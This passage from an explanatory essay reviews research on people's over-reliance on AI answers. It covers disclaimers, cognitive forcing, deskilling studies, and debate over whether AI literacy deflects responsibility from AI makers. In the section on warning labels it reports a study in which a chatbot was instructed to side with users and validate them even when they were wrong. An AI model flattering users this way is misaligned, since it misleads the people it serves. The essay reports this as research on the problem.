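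This is weak support for disclaimers. The reminder did not significantly improve that balance on the bean-counting task. The result on the logic questions was the only significant one among 12 such comparisons across interventions, tasks and definitions of reliance, and chance could easily produce one. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, but each of their participants answered only four questions, probably too few to test for it.

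Later studies are less encouraging. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated their trust in paragraphs of AI advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and trust was high whichever disclaimer they saw. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

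The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as convinced that they were in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The banners could still have had a small benefit, such as reducing the sense of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The result matters for policy because legislators in the United States are considering such labels. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend also improving how the model behaves.

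### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The interface might make them commit to their own answer first, or wait before the advice appears. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports the best-known test. Participants looked at plates of food and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw an AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation, some had to get past a forcing step, and some had no AI.

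When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people with ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. Forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing and explanation groups did about equally well.

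People found the forcing designs more complex to use. Those who said they would like to use a system frequently tended to do worse with it when its advice was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. Forcing most clearly helped people who enjoy mental effort, whose over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Over-reliance among the others fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But the people who enjoy mental effort were the ones who liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations.

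Results since then have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing can sometimes make automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Bo and colleagues tried a version in which the AI argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. Participants resisted bad advice more often on both tasks but took significantly longer, and by one measure they made less use of good advice on the bean-counting task.

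For longer AI outputs, the type of question may matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. According to the abstract, questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But over-reliance in that group was significantly lower only than in the "what if" group, not than in the group with no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group even had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence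 that a badly chosen question can be useless than that a well-chosen one works.

Another approach is to give people an incentive to think. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance comes partly from a task's incentives, not just from the user. In its experiment with 180 people, new incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance. An employer could apply this by counting errors caught as well as documents finished.

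### How interface changes compare with lessons

No trial has compared a lesson with an interface change on the same task, so the evidence does not show which has the larger effect. Both often make people accept more or fewer answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also found mixed results across experiments on improving reliance. The best evidence that people can get better at telling right from wrong answers comes from links to sources and matched wording, both interface changes. The lessons with the clearest effects improved other things, such as follow-up questions and resistance to persuasion.

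An interface change is easy to spread because a company can build it once for all its users, while *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a workshop that took two hours of every pupil's time. But an interface that makes users pause takes up their time with every answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 4% of them wrong, and a 30-second pause before each answer cuts acceptance of wrong ones from 64% to 48%, as forcing did with the food plates. The pauses take 500 minutes and prevent about six accepted errors, or one for every 78 minutes of waiting. That much waiting is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film dates. If the system could identify 100 answers that contained half of the errors, pausing only on those would prevent about three errors, at about 16 minutes each.

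Teaching has the advantage where the interface offers no aid, because a person who has learned to look for an independent source can do it with any chatbot. Little is known about whether people who practise with an aid keep the habit once the aid is gone. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) observes that most experiments last a single session, and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that people judged better with AI help but did not gain lasting skill. The evidence that lessons last is hardly better, since the longest delay before testing in the recent trials was two days.

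Teaching and interface changes also differ in who controls them. A user can apply a lesson whatever the provider does, but can also forget it. The provider decides whether an interface shows sources or hedged answers, and can remove these features in an update. A company competing for users has a reason to remove them, because people tend to dislike friction and prefer confident answers. Deployers also have some control. A hospital could require doctors to enter their own diagnosis before its software shows the AI's, even if the company that built the model would never do this for the public.

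### Combining the two

Interface changes and teaching can each supply what the other lacks. An interface can show people which answer to doubt, but most of Kim's participants didn't open the sources in front of them, and Steyvers's participants couldn't find better answers on their own. A lesson could teach both groups how to use a source. But a lesson on checking is of limited use if nothing indicates which of 200 fluent answers needs to be checked.

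Some researchers want to teach users through the interface itself. *DeBiasMe* (Lim, 2025) argues that AI literacy should include metacognition (monitoring and judging one's own thinking) and proposes a tool for university students that adds "deliberate friction" at two points. Before a student sends a prompt, the tool flags possible bias in the wording and suggests alternatives. After the answer arrives, a diagram links passages to the kinds of bias they may contain. Early versions have gone through usability tests and expert reviews, but no trial has measured whether the tool helps students judge answers better. Because the tool uses AI to detect bias, students would also have to judge its warnings. Lim suggests comparing several models and showing a confidence level for each warning.

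Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tried something similar with 40 students who researched AI's effect on education using Perplexity, an AI search tool. Half of them received prompts as they worked, such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" Other prompts asked whether a response matched their expectations, or suggested exploring the sources for anything they didn't understand. The students believed the system generated the prompts, but a researcher watching over Zoom sent them at set moments, such as when a student stuck to one viewpoint. Students who got the prompts explored more topics and asked more follow-up questions. The task was open-ended and did not test whether students would catch a false statement.

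Ideally, such prompts would become unnecessary. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a coding tool with an "explanation gate", which requires beginners to explain code to a set standard. It proposes that future versions require less explanation as the learner improves. This would reduce annoyance and could leave learners with a lasting skill, though the researchers have yet to test whether the skill lasts. But students who rely on a tool's prompts to know when to doubt an output may never learn to judge this themselves, just as the reasoning diagram led people to do fewer outside checks.

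A few older experiments combined teaching with live help. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) gave people tutorials on the patterns a model used to spot fake hotel reviews, then varying levels of help from the model during the task. With that help, accuracy rose above 70%. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also followed a tutorial with live explanations. But these tutorials taught people to recognise fake reviews, not to judge AI, and the second experiment gave the same people one aid after the other. No published trial appears to have tested AI literacy teaching and an interface change both separately and together.

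Such a trial would need four groups: one with a lesson on checking sources, one with an interface that hedges doubtful answers and links to evidence, one with both and one with neither. Everyone would do the same task with a mixture of right and wrong answers. The combined benefit beyond the two separate ones would be

interaction = (both − lesson only) − (interface only − neither)

Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers with no intervention, 46% with the lesson, 40% with the changed interface, and 29% with both. The lesson alone lowers acceptance by 4 points and the interface alone by 10, so if the effects simply added up, people given both would accept 36%. They accept 29%, so the interaction is −7 points. The researchers would also have to count how often people reject right answers.

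Detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting a simple effect of the same size. If a two-group trial needs 250 people per group to detect a seven-point change, a four-group trial could measure the lesson and the interface separately with the same 500 people. It would need about 2,000 people to detect a seven-point interaction between them. A month later, all four groups should do a new task with an ordinary chatbot that offers no hedges or links. If the people who had only the improved interface did no better than those who had neither, the interface would have helped only while people were using it.

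## Whether regular use of AI weakens the ability to check it

Months of using a chatbot may change how well people judge its answers, whatever lesson or interface they started with. Suppose the translator with the tax question also starts using AI at work, correcting its draft translations instead of writing her own. She can spot a mistranslated idiom today because she has spent years translating idioms herself. If she stops doing that, she may slowly lose the knowledge she needs to check the AI's drafts.

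When machines take over routine tasks and leave people the exceptions, people lose the practice that prepares them for those exceptions. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, and *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) applies her argument to chatbots. Fluent, instant answers may add to the problem by removing the need to stop and think when stuck. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who come to expect immediate answers lose the experience of working through a difficulty. People who lack practice would find errors harder to recognise, and a weaker habit of stopping to think would make them less likely to look for errors.

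### Less effort, dependence and lasting loss

Discussions of this subject often confuse three effects, each of which takes a different comparison to detect.

| Effect | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Less effort during a task | The same kind of task with and without AI |
| Worse performance once AI is removed | Unaided work by people who have just used AI and by people who have not |
| Lasting loss of skill | Unaided work before and after months of AI use, alongside people who did not use it |

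Less effort isn't necessarily harmful, since a person who adds up a long bill with a calculator saves effort and gets the right total. People who perform worse right after using AI may recover by the next day. People can also do badly without AI because they never learned a skill, rather than because they lost it.

Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Among the examples where the question applied, they said that evaluating ideas and checking quality took less effort with AI than without it in 55% and more effort in 16%.

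Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds that a person reported thinking critically, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. These are correlations between self-reports, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort in general with less effort at critical thinking. Some of the reduction in critical thinking may also be sensible, since a person who knows that AI rarely makes mistakes on a routine task has good reason to check it less.

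### Learning with AI and working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned some classes to practise with only their books and notes, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer.

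The scores below are calculated from the averages and adjusted effects in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with practising from only books and notes, practising with the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five points out of 100. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and removed nearly all of the harm to exam scores, but its students still did no better on the exam than those who had only books and notes.

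Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that practice requires. Another possible explanation for the harm on the exam is that students learned the chatbot's mistakes. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But the harm was not clearly greater for the kinds of problem it got wrong more often. Students with the plain chatbot did not believe they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had.

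Because each exam came straight after practice, the experiment measured how much students had just learned, not whether they had lost a skill. The tutor's advantage also may not have come from hints alone, because teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, which the plain chatbot lacked.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect in adults after about 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 585 Americans worked through a set of problems with or without GPT-5 and then did three more alone. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Most of the loss was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain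 part of this gap, although the groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand.

Working adults can also learn less when they use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test taken without it, and they did not finish the learning task faster by a statistically significant margin. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

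Using AI can also help people learn things they still know when they work without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The difference in tasks may explain why these results differ from those at the Turkish school. AI gave the undergraduates more time to read about their topic, whereas the school students needed to practise solving problems, and the chatbot could solve them instead.

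### A month of judging news with AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, which researchers at MIT presented in 2026, comes closer to testing the skill of checking. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, people first judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer, after which they judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

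| What the researchers compared | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same items after and before talking to the AI, averaged over all sessions | +21.3 points |
| New items judged alone straight after the AI session, in week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items judged alone at the start of a session, in week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 points |

All three figures are in percentage points. People judged about four new items at the end of each session, so a 15.3-point fall is equivalent to about three in five people each getting one more item wrong.

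This fall is measured from a week 0 score on items that people judged just after their first conversations with the AI, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from their performance before the study. The proper before-and-after comparison uses scores from the start of each session, which fell by 6.8 points. That fall was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study is therefore better evidence that people judge badly just after using AI than that they lose the skill for weeks.

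The fall in accuracy straight after AI use was almost entirely on fake items, where it dropped about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more willing to believe what they saw, they should have got more of the real items right. They didn't, so they probably became worse at telling real from fake (a lower sensitivity, or d′), unless they were already accepting nearly all the real items.

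The cause is unclear because no group did the same sessions without AI. Participants may have grown bored by the third session, or the random selection may have given them harder items. The sample was also small, and more than a quarter of the people recruited dropped out. Those who stayed discussed only 12 items with the chatbot in a month, much less than many people's everyday use. The researchers had also removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants were always right to agree with it and had no chance to practise catching its errors.

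### Doctors who work without AI after using it

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, are a better test of lasting skill loss because many of them were skilled before they had AI. In one study, before 19 endoscopists in Poland began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this result a "signal" that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

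*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, did not find the same loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before and during their use of AI, and after the researchers withdrew it. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its withdrawal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after withdrawal, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

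The Norwegian trial is reassuring, though it could have missed a moderate loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. It also had no comparison group, and the less experienced doctors reached the last phase nearly two years after starting. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in their later independent work. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two unusually good doctors could account for the difference.

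### Whether the lost skill still matters

Few studies have followed anyone long enough to detect a lasting loss. For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) looked specifically for research on harm and found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of which concerned AI. Most of those relied on self-reports and measured people once. The researchers treat the loss of higher-order thinking as a hypothesis and cite earlier work that found fears of "digital dementia" from older technologies were vastly overstated.

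Even a real loss of skill may not matter if AI does the task well enough. Few people regret being slow at long division. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 passages for the translator, 4% of them contain an error, and she catches 90% of the errors, so four get through. If lack of practice lowers her catch rate to 70%, 12 get through. If the AI meanwhile improves so that only 1% of passages contain an error, three get through, and her clients are better off than before. If the error rate falls only to 2%, six get through, and they are worse off. Her loss of skill therefore leaves clients worse off only if the AI doesn't improve enough to make up for it.

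Losing a skill matters more when people need that skill to find the AI's errors, such as a mistranslated idiom or a growth that the AI failed to mark. It matters most if nobody else will check the work or if the AI may be unavailable.

### What literacy courses could do about it

The skill taught in a one-off course may fade without practice, and the recent trials of such teaching followed people for two days at most. Schools could instead spread short checking exercises across the year in ordinary subjects. A history class might check one AI-written paragraph a month against a textbook, which would also keep up the knowledge of history that checking requires.

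Courses could also teach people how to ask AI for help, instead of only telling them to use it less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them practise with it available, and then tested them again without it. Improvement was related less to how often they asked for help than to whether they kept reasoning for themselves. This finding is correlational, as is the difference between hints and answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The Turkish experiment assigned the type of help at random, but it did so by changing the tool and did not teach students how to use it. Nobody has yet shown that telling people to ask for hints makes them do so when they could easily get a full answer.

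Schools can avoid relying on students' restraint by choosing a tool that guides them towards the answer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British secondary school students in which an AI tutor of this kind, supervised by humans, did at least as well as human tutors. At work, people usually want the answer, and only 13 of the 319 participants in the survey by Lee and colleagues mentioned improving their own skills as a reason to think critically. Employers may therefore have to set aside time for unaided work, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot to keep up their flying skills. The translator could translate one passage in ten herself before she looks at the AI's draft, which would be like cognitive forcing that she imposes on herself. Comparing the two versions would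 help her notice if her skill was slipping.

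## Whether teaching users takes responsibility away from AI makers

A translator who does one passage in ten unaided, so that she can still spot an AI's mistakes, spends her own time guarding against faults in a company's product. Critics of AI literacy object that the companies that make AI systems should remove these faults, and that teaching the public to spot them gives the companies an excuse not to.

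The charge that teaching users takes responsibility away from AI makers combines three claims: that teaching users prevents fewer errors than fixing the systems, that it draws attention and political support away from those fixes, and that it is unfair to blame users for errors they didn't make. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### The case against AI literacy

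*AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, a letter to a medical journal, argues most directly that teaching users takes responsibility away from AI makers. It concerns people who come to see chatbots as superhuman or godlike. The letter argues that this belief is "the predictable outcome of decisions made in the design and marketing" of chatbots, not a misunderstanding that a lesson should correct. Developers profit from the belief that a literacy course tries to remove, because a user who treats a chatbot as an oracle keeps using it and buys a subscription.

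Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, extend the argument to disclaimers. Chatbots give false answers in a confident tone, and OpenAI responds partly with a line telling users to check important information. Maitra and colleagues argue that this shifts the work of verification onto users. They make the same complaint about the companion chatbot Replika, which warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice", and ask why an app that needs such a warning is freely available to teenagers. They want compensation for harm, product recalls and new laws, which they say require more than increasing public AI literacy.

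The theory behind this criticism comes from research on other public problems. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish remedies that help individuals cope with a system (the i-frame) from remedies that change the system's rules (the s-frame). For obesity, calorie labels are an i-frame remedy and a sugar tax is an s-frame one. Both researchers spent much of their careers on i-frame remedies, and they now worry that they unwittingly helped companies resist regulation.

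They describe a recurring pattern. Companies present a problem as a matter of personal responsibility, and behavioural scientists try to help individuals do better. Policymakers hope that this will let them avoid imposing taxes and rules. The help achieves little, while the companies lobby hard over the rules. For example, the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal "carbon footprint" with a calculator that nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004.

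Financial literacy is a closer parallel to AI literacy. Chater and Loewenstein quote a 2008 article by Willis, who argued that American regulators let companies sell complicated loans and investments as long as they disclosed the terms, and turned to education when consumers couldn't understand them. Willis thought the costs of this approach almost certainly outweighed its benefits, partly because it placed the blame for losses on consumers and deflected calls for regulation. Releasing a chatbot with a disclaimer and a free online course looks much like the same approach.

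Blame can also fall on workers who operate a system they barely control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a worker to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the worker protects the technology's reputation instead of the people inside. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and the designers had left out the gauge.

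A clerk who must approve 300 AI summaries a day is in a similar position. The clerk has the final say over each summary but does not control how many are wrong, how the software presents them or how much time there is to read each one. Training could even make the clerk's position worse, because an employer that keeps a record of the course, as the German regulator recommends, can later cite it as proof that the clerk knew about hallucinations.

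The remaining part of the charge concerns inequality. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, argue that people with more education are better at questioning an AI's answers, and that the most capable models go to those who can pay. They draw on earlier literature and report no new data. If they are right, the two disadvantages multiply. Suppose a lawyer with a paid chatbot gets wrong answers 2% of the time and accepts 40% of them, while a cleaner with a free one gets wrong answers 6% of the time and accepts 60%. Per 1,000 answers, the lawyer accepts eight errors and the cleaner 36. A voluntary course that only the lawyer attends might cut the eight to four, but it would not help the cleaner. If the makers halved both chatbots' error rates, the cleaner would accept 18 fewer errors and the lawyer four fewer.

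Lund and Teel also object to what literacy courses teach. They examined four frameworks (UNESCO's, the AILit Framework, and one each from the US Department of Labor and Penn State University) and concluded that all of them train careful consumers of AI and largely ignore who controls it. They explain this by saying that curricula reflect the interests of the institutions behind them, which are "typically the same institutions that create AI systems". This explanation is less convincing, because none of the four frameworks comes from a company that sells AI models. It applies much better to the courses that AI companies offer to schools.

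### The case for teaching users anyway

The simplest defence of teaching users is that some errors will remain whatever the makers do. A developer could prevent false answers by making a chatbot decline every doubtful question, but it would then withhold many right answers too. Users who want an AI that attempts hard questions will therefore get some wrong answers, and someone has to notice them.

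Makers also can't know what each user needs. In the restaurant exercise, even a perfectly accurate chatbot could still have suggested the noisy riverside café if the user hadn't mentioned the elderly couple. A chatbot can ask more questions, but only the user fully understands the purpose, so the user still has to judge whether the answer suits it.

Another argument is that literacy may increase the pressure on companies, because people who understand AI are better able to complain about it. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, argue that the current narrative about AI concentrates power in an elite and limits public engagement. They want a British public education strategy that civil society groups help to write, with technology companies taking part but not dictating it. Lund and Teel object to a narrow kind of literacy, but they also favour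 literacy that prepares people to take part in governing AI.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) explains why this political role depends on both what users know and what the system lets them do. Competent users can't repair a system that gives them no role, and a right of appeal is of little use to people who haven't learned to use it. For example, a company may reject an applicant because of an AI's ranking. Knowing that such rankings can be biased doesn't help her if she has no right to an explanation. Even if she has that right, she may never ask for an explanation because she assumes that the computer was neutral.

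Several writers who share the critics' concerns want both safeguards and AI literacy. Belshaw, in *AGI isn't "coming"*, objects that the term "AI literacy" describes an individual skill and hides the fact that particular companies build AI systems to suit their business models, but he still calls for both. A reply to the letter on deflection, printed in the same journal, agreed that chatbots need safer design and compared them to tobacco and guns, where consumers and manufacturers share responsibility for preventing harm.

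The two remedies are also harder to separate than the charge suggests. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026), on AI agents that carry out tasks for users, argues that "design defaults are literacy interventions" whether or not engineers intend them to be. An agent that asks once for permission to do everything teaches its user nothing about what it will do, while one that asks separately before it reads files, sends emails or spends money shows the user where the risks are. Adding those separate requests is a change to the system that the maker must pay for, and it also educates the user.

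### Whether fixing the system prevents more errors

A hypothetical case, using the formula for accepted errors, shows how much the effects of the two remedies can differ. Suppose people receive a million outputs from an AI, 5% of the outputs are wrong, and people accept 52% of the wrong ones, or 26,000 errors. If training reached a fifth of users, who receive a fifth of the outputs, and cut the share of errors they accept to 45%, the total would fall to 25,300. If the maker instead halved the error rate and people still accepted 52% of the errors, the total would fall to 13,000.

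| Change | Wrong outputs | Errors accepted | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 26,000 | – |
| Training for a fifth of users | 50,000 | 25,300 | 700 |
| Training for all users | 50,000 | 22,500 | 3,500 |
| Error rate halved | 25,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Error rate halved, but users accept 80% of errors | 25,000 | 20,000 | 6,000 |

Training a fifth of users prevents as many errors as lowering the AI's error rate from 5% to about 4.87%. Halving the error rate prevents almost 19 times as many. Halving it helps less if people become less alert as errors become rarer, but even if they accepted every wrong output, they would accept 25,000 errors, 1,000 fewer than before the halving.

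The effect assumed for training, a fall from 52% to 45%, is a fair one. It is about the size of the difference in the Estonian school trial, which chance could explain. Research on other i-frame remedies also gives reason to expect a small effect. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis by DellaVigna and Linos of every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run, 126 trials with 23 million people. A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a default setting, that steers people without forbidding anything. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results. Most trials of AI literacy are small and run by researchers who hoped the lesson would work, so their published effects may also be too large.

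Training can also lead users to reject right answers, which the table doesn't count. The trained fifth of users receive 190,000 right answers. If the course leads them to reject one more in every hundred, they lose 1,900 of them while avoiding 700 wrong ones. Lowering the error rate has no such side effect unless the maker does it by having the system decline more questions.

Fixing the system thus looks much more effective in this case, but a maker can't halve the error rate on request, and the table compares a modest course with a large technical improvement. A fairer test would compare what each remedy achieves for the same money. Nobody has published one, and it would be difficult to do because a company's spending on accuracy also buys many other improvements.

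The two remedies can also affect each other. If the error rate halves and untrained users come to accept 80% of errors while the trained fifth still accept only 45%, training prevents 1,750 errors, more than twice as many as before the improvement. Training would be more useful with a better system because it would protect against complacency. But that benefit depends on trained users staying alert for months while the AI is nearly always right, and no trial of AI literacy has followed people for that long.

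A government can choose between paying for lessons and regulating AI companies, and an AI company can choose between spending on a course and spending on better models. But a school can pick a better tool and can't retrain one, so OpenAI's ability to prevent more errors is no reason for a teacher to cancel a lesson on checking.

### Whether literacy crowds out regulation

The crowding-out claim is that people who see an easy remedy become less willing to support a demanding one. Chater and Loewenstein base it partly on six experiments that Loewenstein published in 2019 with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. The researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a green energy nudge, which would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out, and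 were free to choose both.

| Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support for the tax with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online participants, tax described briefly | 72% | 63% |
| The same experiment, tax described as costly to households | 46% | 38% |
| 802 online participants, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| The same experiment, unrelated nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% |
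| 641 public policy graduates, asked about the tax before or after the nudge | 76% | 59% |

Support for the tax fell whenever the nudge addressed the same problem, although the two falls in the experiment with 800 people were small enough to be due to chance. The unrelated pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies. The effect also appeared when the researchers paired a nudge to save for retirement with an expansion of social security, although it was weaker among the policy graduates, more than half of whom said they held or had held a job that influenced policy. In a further experiment, asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which suggests that only the easy remedy reduces support for the demanding one.

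The researchers think that nudges give people false hope of solving a problem cheaply. In most of the experiments, participants rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% among people who had considered the nudge first, but 72% among those who had also read that the nudge would have little effect on emissions. Support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling people that a remedy is weak seems to prevent most of the loss of support for a stronger one.

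These were hypothetical decisions in a survey, but Chater and Loewenstein also cite a field experiment by Werfel in Japan. Werfel randomly assigned some households to report what they did to save energy, and those households were less supportive of a carbon tax afterwards. A later meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduces support for policy, but only slightly.

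No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist. Maitra and colleagues apply the idea to AI by citing research on climate debates, which they say shows that stories about individuals and stories about systems compete for limited public attention. This research makes crowding out plausible for AI, but it is not evidence that literacy programmes cause it.

The effect may be weaker with AI, for two reasons. A carbon tax raises people's fuel and heating bills, so they have a motive to believe that a painless alternative will work. Rules on chatbot accuracy would impose most of their visible costs on companies, so the public would have less motive to believe in an alternative. Lessons on AI also differ from nudges in what they tell people. Someone who has just learned how confidently a chatbot invents sources may well become more supportive of regulation.

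Teaching users could also crowd out other measures by using up money and time, as Chater and Loewenstein point out. This seems unlikely for most school programmes. The healthcare provider that paid for Utah's travelling sessions would presumably not have spent its $500,000 on making chatbots more accurate. Crowding out is more plausible in a legislature, where members have limited time and can pass a popular bill on AI education in place of a contentious one on liability. Even there, the two can coexist, as in the EU's AI Act, which includes a duty to support literacy alongside many duties on the companies that build AI.

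The BP comparison only partly fits. BP earned money from the fuel that caused the problem, whereas an AI company usually gains customers when its models make fewer errors. But its interests diverge from its users' when they find the safer design less appealing, such as a chatbot that hedges, disagrees or suggests asking a doctor. The letter on deflection is about this kind of problem. Companies are therefore most likely to use lessons as an excuse for inaction when a fix would make users like the product less or spend less time on it.

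An experiment could test whether offering to teach users weakens support for holding AI makers responsible. Researchers could ask one group whether they support a law that makes AI companies liable for certain errors. They could ask a second group the same question after offering them a national literacy programme, and a third group after making the same offer and telling them what trials have found about such programmes. If support started at 65%, about 370 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a ten-point fall. If support fell in the second group but not in the third, advocates of literacy could avoid this loss of support by being candid about how little a course achieves.

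### Who should have the duty to check

The claim about fairness depends on what "responsibility" means. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three senses: having done something and being liable for it, having a duty of care for a task, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. People can have one without the others. A doctor who follows a wrong AI diagnosis has to justify that decision, even if the hospital pays the damages and the software company had the duty to test the product.

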